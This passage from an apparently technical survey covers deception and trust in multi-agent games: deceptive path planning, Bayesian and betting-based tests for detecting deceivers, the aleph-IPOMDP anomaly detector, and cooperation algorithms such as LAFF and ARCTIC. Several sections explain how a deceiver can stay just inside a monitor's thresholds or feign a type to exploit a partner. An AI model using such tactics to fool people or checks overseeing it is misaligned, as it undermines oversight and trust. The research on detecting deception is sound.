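For an observer who can intervene, information about the goal matters only if it arrives in time to change what the observer does. If the guard in the table could move, the partner would gain little by starting in the wrong direction, because the real goal becomes the more likely one when the partner is five steps from it, whether it goes there directly or through (2,2). The deception helps only if, by then, the observer has already committed itself or sent its guard too far the wrong way.

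### Deceiving an observer who learns

An observer who meets the partner repeatedly can learn its habits. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, ran sequences of 400 journeys on grids with five candidate goals. The observer was a neural network first trained on honest paths. It saw the first 40% to 60% of each journey and estimated the probability of each goal. After each journey, the observer saw the full path and the true goal and updated itself, and the partner saw the observer's probabilities.

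Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model did fairly well at first because the observer had seen little deception. But the model's routes hardly varied, and the observer soon learned to recognise them. A partner that adjusted its behaviour after every journey also became predictable, because it was always responding to the observer's previous state. By the last journey, the observer identified the true goal early in the path in both cases.

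Cao and colleagues' own method also adjusts after every journey. After every second journey, it also revises the behaviour from which those adjustments start, choosing a starting point that should work well once both sides have updated. The partner using this method kept the probability assigned to its true goal lower than any other partner did throughout the 400 journeys, though its paths were slightly longer. Its routes spread out over time, while those of the partner that only reacted stayed tightly clustered. The coin toss in the guard example would also lead one to expect varied routes.

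Cao and colleagues also tested partners against pirates who tried to intercept them by heading for whichever goal the observer thought most likely. The partners and observers had been through 50, 200 or 400 journeys together. The pirates caught every kind of partner more often as the observer gained experience, but the rate rose most slowly for partners using the new method. The test favoured the partner in one respect, because after each trip it learned what probability the observer had given each destination, which a real convoy would rarely learn about its enemy.

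## Telling a pretended type from a real one

A friendly record may come from an honest partner or from a patient deceiver. How much the modeller can learn from it depends on how likely a deceiver was to produce the same record.

### When behaviour is evidence

Suppose an honest partner is friendly in every round. The modeller gives a 10% prior probability to a deceiver who imitates this with probability m each round. After n friendly rounds in a row, Bayes' rule gives

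P(deceiver) = 0.1m<sup>n</sup> / (0.1m<sup>n</sup> + 0.9).

| Chance of imitation per round (m) | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.6% | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| 0.9 | 6.2% | 1.3% | 0.0003% |

If m is 1, both partners produce any given record with the same probability, so the modeller learns nothing about which type it faces, however long it watches. No test that uses only behaviour can help, because it gives the same result for a perfect imitator as for an honest partner.

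The modeller rarely knows m. Suppose half of the deceivers imitate perfectly and the other half have m = 0.9. Twenty friendly rounds reduce the suspicion to 5.9%. About nine in ten of the deceivers who have stayed friendly that long are perfect imitators, so more friendly rounds can't reduce the suspicion below about 5.3%.

A flawless record can even be evidence that a partner is deceptive. If honest partners slip in 5% of rounds and a deceiver never does, twenty friendly rounds in a row raise the probability that the partner is a deceiver from 10% to 24%, so a careful deceiver would slip about as often as honest partners do.

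### What the pretence costs

A modeller that can't detect a pretence may still be able to make it unprofitable. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an agent deceives only if doing so earns it at least as much as any other plan. It describes the typical deception as a gambit, in which the deceiver first accepts a loss to create a false belief and later gains from that belief.

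Let c be what the partner gives up each round by acting honestly, and let S be the extra it can win by dropping the pretence. Pretending for n rounds leaves the partner better off only if S is greater than nc, so the modeller can prevent it from gaining by deception by always keeping S below nc. If c is 2, the modeller can risk just under 20 after ten rounds and just under 40 after twenty. S includes everything the partner can take before the modeller reacts, so if the modeller needs five rounds to notice a betrayal, it can risk only a fifth as much in each round.

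The seller in the earlier two-round sale used the same principle. It kept the chance of a price cut just below 1/5, so a high-value buyer who refused the first offer gave up a gain of 1 for a slightly smaller expected saving.

In a zero-sum game, the modeller gains whatever the deceiver loses by pretending, so this limit works much like the account of gifts. In a mixed-interest game, a betrayal that gains the partner 20 might lose the modeller 200, so the limit removes the motive for deception without capping the modeller's loss. The limit also works only on partners who plan ahead. A partner that has already given up payoff by playing honestly for ten rounds, for whatever reason, can't recover it, so taking the stake is then pure gain.

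The limit doesn't help against a partner who loses nothing by being honest. A contractor earns its normal profit on every small job done well, whether or not it plans to disappear with a large deposit. Here c is 0, so even a long good record justifies no stake. The modeller could look for tasks on which a deceiver would lose by being honest, or rely on the value of future business. If the contractor earns 1 a round and values each round 90% as much as the one before, betrayal forfeits 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so it would lose overall by taking a stake below 9. This second limit doesn't depend on the past record, and it falls to 0 in a round the contractor knows is the last.

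### Testing a partner against a stated strategy

An imperfect imitator leaves evidence. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) tests one hypothesis about a partner's behaviour without comparing it to alternatives. After each round, a program simulates what a partner who followed the hypothesis might have done, and scores how well the simulated and real actions fit the hypothesis. It rejects the hypothesis if the real score would be very unusual for such a partner.

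The test was often nearly 100% accurate with partners whose action probabilities changed randomly from round to round. A version that looked only at overall action frequencies did badly, because those frequencies even out over a long match and make different partners look alike.

The test was less reliable at rejecting wrong hypotheses about partners who react to the modeller, because the modeller might never do anything that would show the hypothesis was wrong. Accuracy improved significantly when the modeller acted at random, which provoked more kinds of response. This weakness matters for deception because a deceiver may behave just like an honest partner until the modeller trusts it with a large sum.

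*Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) applies two standard statistical tests together to play in rock-paper-scissors and similar games. A chi-squared test checks whether the partner's action frequencies match a stated mixed strategy. A runs test counts unbroken stretches of the same action to check whether the actions are independent. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors uses each almost equally often but produces 50 runs in 50 rounds, while uniform random play averages about 34.

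Ganzfried applied the tests to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds against a computer. The combined test rejected uniform play for 195 of them, 168 on the runs test alone. He concludes that the other 305 were following the uniform strategy, but the data can't support that. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, would still have about a 50% chance of passing the frequency test over 50 rounds.

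Ganzfried suggests playing an equilibrium strategy at first and exploiting the partner only if the test rejects the hypothesis that the partner is playing an equilibrium strategy too. This avoids risky responses to patterns that are probably due to chance. It doesn't protect against a partner who fakes a bias during the trial period, since that partner wants the test to reject the hypothesis.

Most such tests set the false-alarm rate for a single check, so a modeller that checks after every round is more likely to raise a false alarm at some point. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *Test-then-Punish* (2026) avoid this problem by treating the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The modeller starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the partner follows the stated strategy. If the claim is true, the money can't grow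 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/γ is at most γ. The modeller can therefore check as often as it likes and reject the claim if the money reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Suppose the stated strategy is uniform play, and the modeller bets on 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Each time the partner plays rock, the modeller's money is multiplied by 0.50/(1/3) = 1.5, and each other action multiplies it by 0.75. If the partner really has this bias, the money reaches 20 after about 50 rounds. Lowering the false-alarm limit to 1% raises the target to 100 and the wait to about 80 rounds.

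The first of these papers tests whether play is consistent with equilibrium by betting on whether a player could have earned more by deviating. The test does not need a particular strategy as its hypothesis, but it uses the player's payoffs, which a partner pretending to be another type may be hiding.

### Noticing a deceiver one cannot model

Alon and colleagues' method, *ℵ-IPOMDP* (aleph-IPOMDP), tests every type on the modeller's list and changes strategy if none fits. It extends the interactive POMDP, a framework for planning under uncertainty about a partner's type and beliefs.

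An agent's level measures how deeply it reasons about others. A level −1 agent reacts without modelling anyone, a level 0 agent models its partner as level −1, and a level 1 agent models its partner as level 0. An agent can't correctly model a partner who reasons more deeply than it does, because that partner's reasoning includes a model of the agent itself.

Their main test was a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender has 1 unit and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The level 0 receiver considers two kinds of sender:

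- A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability. Refusing can't influence it, so the receiver accepts everything.
- A threshold sender starts near 0 and raises its offer after a refusal, as long as it can keep a minimum share of 0.1 or 0.5. The receiver therefore refuses low offers.

A level 1 sender exploits this difference by pretending to be random. It opens with a high offer, which a threshold sender would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make a long run of low offers as any other particular sequence, so the receiver keeps believing that the sender is random. On average, the deceivers kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

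ℵ-IPOMDP adds the following procedure to the receiver's reasoning in each round.

1. The receiver simulates many sequences of play for each type on its list.
2. It checks whether the sender's behaviour is typical of that type. For example, it compresses the observed offers with the file-compression program gzip and compares the result with the simulated sequences. Repeated offers compress unusually well.
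3. It checks whether its total reward falls within the usual range for that type.
4. It permanently rules out any type that fails either check.
5. If no type remains, it stops relying on its model. In a zero-sum game it switches to a safe strategy, and in the ultimatum game it refuses all further offers, which leaves both players with nothing.

The receiver doesn't need to understand the deception. The deceiver knows about the checks and can predict when they will fail, so the threat of refusal affects its offers from the start.

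In the 2024 simulations, deceptive senders still pretended to be random, but they had to vary their offers and leave the receiver a plausible total. With one setting of the checks, the ratio of the sender's total to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Senders who needed to keep at least 0.5 took part only when the checks were loose. But a lower ratio didn't always increase the receiver's reward. Against senders who needed only 0.1, some settings made little difference to the receiver's reward, while others cut it by more than half.

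The second test was a zero-sum game with two possible payoff tables, in which only the row player might know which table applied. A level 1 row player misled a level 0 column player by first acting as if the other table applied, but a level 2 column player detected the deception and exploited it. When the deceiving row player used ℵ-IPOMDP, it noticed the column player's unusual replies and switched to its safe strategy. This protected it from exploitation, and both players then got 0 a round.

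*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, restates the definition of deception as four necessary conditions but tests the method on the same two games. Other recent work applies related ideas to language models. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) uses a language model as an anomaly detector to look for malicious teammates without information about their task. *AVCORP* (2026) takes the opposite approach to ℵ-IPOMDP, using agents in the hidden-role game Avalon that try to work out what another player wants them to believe, and why.

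### False alarms and staying under the threshold

A receiver that uses strict checks also punishes honest partners. In the ultimatum game, a random sender offers 0.5 on average, so a receiver who accepts everything expects 6 units over 12 rounds. If it wrongly concludes after four rounds that the sender is a deceiver, it refuses the other eight offers and gives up 4 of those 6 units. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, strict settings reduced what the receiver earned from random senders. With the reward check set at 0.3, only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles pass, so a real random sender fails any given check more than half the time. Because the receiver never reinstates a type, later rounds can only add to these errors.

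When deceivers are rare, most of the partners flagged by even a fairly accurate test can be honest. Suppose a test catches 80% of deceivers and wrongly flags 5% of honest partners. If 10% of partners are deceivers, 36% of those flagged are honest. If only 1% are deceivers, 86% of those flagged are honest. Refusing all further dealings with flagged partners would then mostly hurt honest ones, and lowering the stake would hurt them less. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a degree of fit, which would allow a milder response.

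In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues simulated agents that reasoned about others at different depths. Deep reasoning helped agents doubt real deceivers, but agents that reasoned too deeply for the situation saw intended harm where there was none.

A deceiver who knows the test can also stay just inside its limits, as the senders in the ultimatum game did. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control.

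The betting test shows how much such a deceiver can take. Suppose an honest supplier accidentally delivers poor goods 10% of the time, and the modeller bets on a rate of 20%. Each poor delivery doubles the modeller's money, and each good one multiplies it by 8/9. A supplier with full control over quality can make up to 18 poor deliveries in the first 100 without the money reaching 20, compared with an average of 10 for an honest supplier. In the first 1,000, it can make up to 148, compared with an average of 100.

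The supplier can therefore keep its rate of poor deliveries near 14.5% indefinitely. The modeller can reduce the number of extra poor deliveries by adjusting its bets to the rate it observes, but the supplier can still get away with some. If each poor delivery costs the modeller 2, a supplier that cheats without being caught by the original test can cost it up to 96 more over 1,000 deliveries than an honest supplier's accidents would.

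## Safety when interests partly overlap

Any limit on loss needs a baseline, which so far has been the safety value. In a two-player zero-sum game, the modeller can't expect more than this against a competent opponent. When both sides can gain, the safety value may be far below what they could earn together, and a modeller that refuses to risk getting less than the safety value may never earn more.

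Two standard games show the problem. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The table gives the modeller's payoffs, and the partner's are the same with the roles swapped.

| Game | Modeller's action | Partner hunts stag or cooperates | Partner hunts hare or defects |
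|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Hare | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 4 | 1 |

Hunting hare guarantees 3, the safety value of the stag hunt. A modeller that hunts stag with probability x expects 3 + x if the partner hunts stag and 3 − 3x if it hunts hare, so it risks 3x to gain x. This raises its expected payoff if the partner hunts stag more than 75% of the time, but a loss limit of zero rules it out however likely the partner is to hunt stag. Letting the modeller risk the gifts it has accumulated doesn't help either, because hunting hare yields 3 whatever the partner does, so there are never any gifts to risk.

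In the prisoner's dilemma, the safety value is 1. Cooperating with probability x lowers a player's expected payoff in that round by x against any partner, and the player can recover this loss only by changing what the partner does later. A player can accumulate gifts, because defecting against a cooperator earns 3 more than the safety value. But a modeller that waits for a gift before cooperating defects until it gets one, so two such modellers defect forever.

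The worst case is also quite plausible in both games, since a partner may hunt hare out of caution or defect out of selfishness. A useful standard has to allow for such partners without assuming that every partner is like them.

### A target class, and a floor for everyone else

*New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and Shoham, 2004) proposed three requirements for a learning algorithm. It should earn close to the best-response payoff against a chosen class of partners, which later work calls *targeted optimality*. It should earn close to its safety value against everyone else. Against a copy of itself, it should earn close to the payoff of an equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. *Learning Against Opponents with Bounded Memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) extended the target class to partners who react only to a limited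 number of recent rounds.

Chakraborty and Stone (2010), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, developed an algorithm, CMLeS, that needs only an upper limit on the partner's memory. It keeps a separate model for each memory length and picks the shortest length beyond which more history doesn't improve its predictions. It then plans a near-best response over many rounds. If no length fits, it plays the strategy that guarantees the safety value.

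Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action, has a memory of one round. In the prisoner's dilemma above, constant cooperation earns 3 a round against it, alternating between cooperation and defection earns 2, and constant defection earns 1. A patient CMLeS player therefore learns to cooperate. In the stag hunt, it hunts stag with partners whose behaviour makes that profitable and otherwise hunts hare.

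Chakraborty and Stone exclude partners who never forgive. A *grim trigger* player cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. The modeller can discover this rule only by defecting, after which it can never again earn 3 a round. They also give no guarantee against a partner who knows exactly how CMLeS makes decisions and sets out to fool it.

Chakraborty and Stone require less of self-play than Powers and Shoham do. All copies of their algorithm compute the same equilibrium, which in the published version is an equilibrium of a single round. Two copies therefore defect in the prisoner's dilemma and get 1 each, although Chakraborty and Stone note that the algorithm could aim for an equilibrium of the repeated game instead. In the stag hunt, both stag and both hare are equilibria, so the result depends on which one the copies compute.

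In one test, CMLeS played a three-player prisoner's dilemma against two players who defected if it had defected in any of the last five rounds. CMLeS identified their memory length after about 2,000 rounds and played nearly optimally by about 16,000. An earlier algorithm had to explore every possible ten-round history, of which there are about a billion, and did much worse. But most dealings between two parties last far fewer than 16,000 rounds.

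### Telling a selfish partner from a hostile one

A modeller that expects only a few rounds needs a standard for a single decision. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) proposes the *restricted Stackelberg response with safety*. This method assumes that the partner plays as predicted with probability w and otherwise best responds to the modeller's mixed strategy. It chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff under this assumption, considering only strategies whose worst-case payoff is within r of the safety value.

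A lower w protects against a partner who pursues its own interests, and a lower r protects against one who does the most damage it can. A limit on worst-case loss alone isn't always enough. Damer and Gini describe a game in which the partner can punish the modeller equally whatever the modeller does. Every strategy then has the same worst case, so any limit allows a full best response to the prediction.

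In the stag hunt, the loss limit caps the modeller's probability of hunting stag at r/3. A partner who knew the modeller's strategy would also hunt stag if that probability were at least 3/4, so the modeller can persuade such a partner to hunt stag only if r is at least 2.25. If r is 3 and w is below 1/4, the modeller hunts stag every time, even when it predicts that the partner will always hunt hare, because its expected payoff from stag is 4(1 − w), which is more than the 3 it would get from hare. If r is 1, the modeller hunts stag only a third of the time, and only if w is above 3/4, even when it predicts that the partner will always hunt stag.

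The first of these results depends on the partner knowing the modeller's strategy. Damer and Gini make this assumption for convenience, since neither player really moves first. A partner who has never met the modeller might still hunt hare.

Damer (2019), in *Cooperation in Games*, sets r with the allowance from Safe Policy Selection, and sets w by estimating how likely the partner is to follow the prediction rather than best respond. No values of r and w produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the method treats each round separately and defecting always earns more in a single round. For repeated play, Damer has a separate method in which the modeller estimates how much weight the partner gives to the modeller's payoff, then gives slightly more weight to the partner's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who values the other's payoff at more than a third of its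 own prefers to cooperate. Damer acknowledges that a partner can take advantage of this method by ignoring the modeller's attempts at cooperation.

*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) defines an equilibrium that accounts for the risk of a hostile partner. In the version most useful to a modeller, the partner minimises the modeller's payoff with probability ε and otherwise best responds to the modeller's strategy. The modeller best responds to this mixture. Such an equilibrium exists for every ε, but computing one is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

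Ganzfried's first example is a game of chicken in which two drivers head for a one-lane bridge. A driver who goes straight gains 1 if the other swerves, a driver who swerves alone loses 1, and each loses 10 if they crash. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time. Swerving 90% of the time remains a safe equilibrium strategy for the modeller while ε is at most 0.1. Above that, the modeller always swerves. In a second example, a guard protects one of three targets. For ε between 0.314 and 0.569, the guard's safe equilibrium strategy differs from both its Nash equilibrium strategy and its safest strategy.

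In the stag hunt, both players can hunt stag in a safe equilibrium if ε is at most 1/4, because the modeller then expects a payoff of at least 3. But hunting hare together is a safe equilibrium at every ε, and the definition does not specify which equilibrium the players should choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, the modeller defects at every ε. So neither one-round standard covers how a modeller could earn a partner's cooperation over time.

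### Refusing less than a fair share

A modeller that learns to cooperate with many kinds of partner can also teach them to take advantage of it. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) illustrates this with its own version of chicken, in which each player either yields or presses their claim. Each gets 0.5 if both yield and 0 if both press. If only one presses, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. As in Hawk-Dove, a partner who always presses can get 1 from a modeller that best responds. The modeller still gets its safety value of 0.25, so this exploitation does not breach a loss limit.

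Their algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), instead compares payoffs with those of a fair agreement, the *egalitarian bargaining solution*, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their safety values. In this version of chicken, the players use a shared random signal to take turns pressing, and each averages 0.625. Both players hunt stag in the stag hunt and cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

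LAFF can enforce an agreement if a partner who breaks it would lose more from the punishment than it gained. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a partner who defects against a cooperator gains 1. A round of mutual defection then leaves it 2 worse off than cooperation would, so one round of punishment is enough. In the stag hunt, a partner who stops hunting stag jointly loses 1 immediately, so LAFF doesn't need to punish it.

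LAFF starts with the approach that could give it the highest payoff and moves on when its average payoff falls clearly short of the target for that approach. It tries learning a best response, then enforcing the bargain that favours it most, then enforcing the fair agreement, and finally playing safe. It also returns to learning between these stages. If its payoff while learning stays below a fairness threshold by more than learning errors can explain, it switches to enforcing the fair agreement. It does the same if the partner gets more than its fair share while LAFF is playing safe.

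The guarantee covers three classes of partner.

| Partner | How it behaves | What LAFF's average payoff approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Follows a fixed rule based on recent rounds | The best-response payoff, if that is at least the fairness threshold |
| Follower | Learns a best response once LAFF settles on a strategy | The fair payoff if the partner insists on it, or LAFF's best enforceable bargain if the partner accepts anything |
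| Adversarial | May do anything | The safety value, if the partner earns clearly less than its fair share while LAFF plays safe |

With high probability, the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than about T<sup>2/3</sup>, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. LAFF also guarantees that a bounded-memory partner cannot average more than its fair share in the long run if it leaves LAFF with clearly less than the fairness threshold and would earn more than its fair share if LAFF played safe. Such a partner therefore has no reason to prefer bullying to a fair agreement.

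Both results assume that the players know all the payoffs and that LAFF is given the number of past rounds that matter. A bounded-memory partner must also have a nonzero probability of taking every action in every situation. The second guarantee requires that an enforceable fair agreement exists.

Punishing a bully can push LAFF below its safety value. If the partner in DiGiovanni and Tewari's game presses in every round, LAFF ends up enforcing turn-taking for the rest of the match. It then averages at most 0.125, half of what it could get by yielding. The bully averages at most 0.5, less than its fair share of 0.625. The punishment therefore makes sense only if partners know about it when they choose their strategies or can still change course, because against a partner who will press whatever happens, it lowers LAFF's payoff without changing the partner's behavior.

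DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in 11 games with 200,000 rounds per match. Against a bully program, LAFF averaged 0.55 and the bully 0.61. When an ordinary learner played the bully, the learner averaged 0.68 and the bully 0.85. Two LAFF players averaged 0.77 and 0.74. If two users choose programs knowing these results, LAFF is a best response to LAFF, though it scores only 0.01 more than the next-best program. An ordinary learner paired with a bully is also an equilibrium. If both users choose the bully, each hoping the other will choose the ordinary learner, their programs average less than 0.5.

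LAFF's experimental results only partly matched the theory. In three games, its shortfall against some partners it should have handled kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that its switching tests were hard to tune or the matches were too short. They also concede that a fixed fairness threshold may prevent cooperation with a partner with a different but reasonable idea of fairness.

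### Staking a little on cooperation

Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, keep the safety value as the baseline but let the modeller start with a small amount it may lose, which they call *risk capital*. A partner can always answer cooperation with defection, so a modeller with no risk capital can't cooperate first. If cooperation brings a return, the modeller can risk that return in later rounds.

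Suppose the partner in the prisoner's dilemma above defects in the first round and then cooperates with the probability the modeller used in the previous round. The modeller starts with 0.01 of risk capital. Cooperating with probability x risks x, so it cooperates with probability 0.01 and uses up its risk capital. In the second round the modeller defects and the partner cooperates with probability 0.01, which earns the modeller 0.03 above the safety value on average. The modeller risks that 0.03 in the third round by cooperating with probability 0.03. The amount it risks triples every two rounds, and from the eleventh round it always cooperates. If the partner never cooperates, the modeller loses 0.01 in total.

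A smaller stake delays full cooperation only slightly, since dividing the stake by three adds two rounds. Roman and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the loss from starting cautiously stops growing once the modeller cooperates fully, so it is a negligible part of the total in a long match.

The argument works only if the partner responds to the modeller's intended probabilities, and Roman and colleagues build this assumption into the belief they use to encourage cooperation. A real partner usually sees only actions. Suppose the partner defects until it has seen the modeller cooperate once. Until then, the modeller can't distinguish it from a partner who always defects. A modeller that can lose at most 0.01 to a constant defector has at most a 1% chance of ever cooperating with it, so in at least 99% of matches with the waiting partner, neither side ever cooperates.

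A stake of 1 solves this problem because it lets the modeller cooperate once with certainty. Over 1,000 rounds, the modeller then loses 1 point against a partner that always defects. If the partner defects first and then copies the modeller's last action, the modeller earns 2,995 points, compared with 1,000 from always defecting.

In the stag hunt above, the starting risk capital matters even more. With none, the modeller hunts hare forever, even beside a partner who always hunts stag. If it starts with 0.01, it can hunt stag with probability 1/300 in the first round. With the same partner, its capital then grows by a third each round, so it hunts stag every time from the 21st round.

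The algorithm, ARCTIC, gives weight ε to the belief that the partner will reward cooperation and the remaining weight to the belief that the partner is hostile. It updates ε after each round in the same way as the account of gifts. Roman and colleagues trained neural-network agents on this principle and had them play 100 rounds. With their payoffs, constant cooperation earns each player 75 in the prisoner's dilemma and 100 in the stag hunt, and the safety value totals 25 in both. Their stag hunt pays a hare hunter more when the partner hunts stag, so ARCTIC can build up capital in that game starting from zero.

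| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma: with its own kind | Prisoner's dilemma: against a defector | Stag hunt: with its own kind | Stag hunt: against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.0 | 25.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Always expects cooperation to be rewarded | 55.2 | 9.9 | 98.7 | 0.3 |
| ARCTIC, no starting capital | 34.1 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, starting capital of 1 | 45.4 | 24.6 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

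With no starting capital, two ARCTIC agents in the stag hunt earned little more than the safety value. Starting capital raised their score together by about 46 points and lowered an agent's score against a defector by only about a quarter of a point. They still earned less together than ordinary learners, who cooperated freely but earned almost nothing against a defector.

ARCTIC requires knowing the safety value and identifying what counts as cooperation, which is difficult in larger settings. It also doesn't protect the modeller's share of the gains. Roman and colleagues note that a partner could hold the modeller to less than a fair share as long as the modeller earns more than the safety value. LAFF is designed to resist such a partner, but doing so can leave the modeller with less than the safety value.

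### Partners no learner can always cooperate with

CMLeS, LAFF and ARCTIC can guarantee more than the safety value only with certain kinds of partner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that some such restriction is unavoidable, even for partners who always forgive.

They consider a game repeated forever in which the modeller knows the payoffs but not the partner's strategy. The partner is *open-ended*, meaning that if the modeller commits to an action for good, the modeller's long-run average payoff doesn't depend on what happened before. Early mistakes therefore do no lasting harm, whereas against grim trigger a single defection can lower the modeller's payoff forever. The modeller aims for a long-run average payoff as high as it would have got by playing the best single action from the start.

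The proof uses a game in which both players pick one of N actions, and the modeller gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For every learning algorithm, there is an open-ended partner against whom it falls short in the long run by at least about ½((N − 2)/N)<sup>2</sup> per round. This bound is about 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

The proof constructs the partner from the learner's own algorithm.

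1. Suppose the learner eventually settles on one action. The partner picks at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. From then on, it matches only the action that the learner was least likely to settle on and otherwise keeps picking at random. The learner usually stays with another action and never finds out.
2. Suppose instead that the learner never stops exploring. Each time it tries an action, the partner works out how long it is likely to continue, picks at random for that long, and would start matching only afterwards. With ten actions, the learner averages about 0.1, although any action it had kept to would have earned 1.
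3. Some learners might do either. One of the two partners still causes a shortfall of at least the stated size.

A partner like this needs to know the learner's algorithm and has no obvious reason to behave as it does. If the payoffs are shared, it sacrifices its own payoff along with the learner's. When a learner might or might not settle, the partner's strategy may also be uncomputable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

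Less contrived partners cause a milder form of the same difficulty. Earlier positive results assumed that a trial of some fixed length is enough to evaluate an action, whatever happened before. Fictitious play breaks this assumption because a partner using it takes longer to adjust as the history of play grows. In the corridor game, if the modeller steps left for 1,000 rounds and then tries stepping right, such a partner takes about another 1,000 rounds to follow. A trial of any fixed length can therefore end too soon, even though the partner would eventually adjust.

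Each positive result avoids the impossibility by narrowing the range of partners or guaranteeing less. CMLeS assumes the partner has limited memory, which excludes fictitious play over the full history, and aims only for the safety value against other partners. LAFF allows a follower's delay to grow in proportion to the time before LAFF settles, but requires the follower to learn a best response after that delay. The first partner in the impossibility proof never learns to match most actions, and the second may wait longer than LAFF allows. ARCTIC limits losses against any partner, but its gains depend on a partner who rewards cooperation.

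Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that the partner adapts for a reason. For example, one could assume that its strategy is the simplest best response to some belief about the modeller. A partner who is certain that the modeller will always choose the same action would have no reason to use a grim trigger, because playing the matching action earns as much. They did not develop a learning algorithm with guarantees under this assumption.

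## Unknown teammates who may err or sabotage

A true teammate wants the same result as the modeller and has no reason to mislead it. The two can still fail if the modeller misreads how its teammate intends to reach that result. *Ad hoc teamwork* means cooperating with teammates without joint training or prior agreement. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind the field: there is no prior coordination, the modeller can't control its teammates, and everyone shares an objective. Teammates may also have goals of their own, as long as these don't conflict with the shared task. For example, a footballer with a bonus for scoring may dribble when others expect a pass, which can look selfish even though the player is still trying to help the team win.

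*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests whether language models can work in this way without special training, using natural language and no agreed protocol.

A robust teammate should cope with unfamiliar habits and limit the damage if a supposed teammate has another goal. Most of the field has worked only on coping with unfamiliar habits. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) still lists collaborative teammates among the key assumptions.

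### Misreading a willing teammate

In the earlier corridor game, walkers get 1 for passing and 0 for colliding. Suppose the modeller expects its teammate to step left, but the teammate habitually steps right. If the modeller plays its best response to that prediction, the walkers collide and get 0, although both wanted to pass.

If the modeller steps left with probability x, it earns x with a left-stepper and 1 − x with a right-stepper. These payoffs always add up to 1, so whatever caution gains when the model is wrong, it loses when the model is right. If the model wrongly predicts a left-stepper, a coin toss recovers half of the lost payoff. Stepping right recovers all of it, but earns 0 if the model is correct. Caution therefore lowers the expected payoff whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, switching from paper to uniform play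 gave up 0.25 if the model was right and saved 1 if the opponent always played scissors.

A second round helps more than caution does. If the teammate keeps to its side, the modeller can switch after one collision and avoid any more. But if both walkers switch after every collision, they will keep colliding forever. If each tosses a coin after a collision to decide whether to switch, they collide twice on average, including the first collision.

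### Training against the worst mix of partners

An agent that must work with strangers usually practises with a set of training partners. If each partner is equally likely, the agent learns a policy that suits that mix, which may not be the mix it meets later. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) instead lets an imaginary opponent choose the probabilities. This *minimax-Bayes* training repeats three steps.

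1. The agent plays with each training partner and with copies of itself.
2. The algorithm raises the probability of the partners with whom the agent did badly.
3. The algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to earn more under the new probabilities.

Because the imaginary opponent can put all the probability on a single partner, an exact solution has the highest possible worst-case payoff over the training set. Finding the worst probabilities first and then best responding to them would not guarantee that payoff. In the corridor, the worst mix is half left-steppers and half right-steppers, and every strategy earns 0.5 against it. Always stepping left is therefore a best response to that mix, but it earns 0 with a right-stepper, and only the coin toss guarantees 0.5 with either partner.

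The partner may also cause a low payoff. If one training partner always blocks the corridor, the agent gets 0 whatever it does. The imaginary opponent then always picks the blocker, and the agent learns nothing about the others. Villin and colleagues rule out such partners by assuming that the agent's behaviour always affects its payoff.

The alternative is to minimise the worst-case *regret*, which here means the best payoff available with a partner minus what the agent earns with that partner. The blocker causes no regret, so it no longer affects training.

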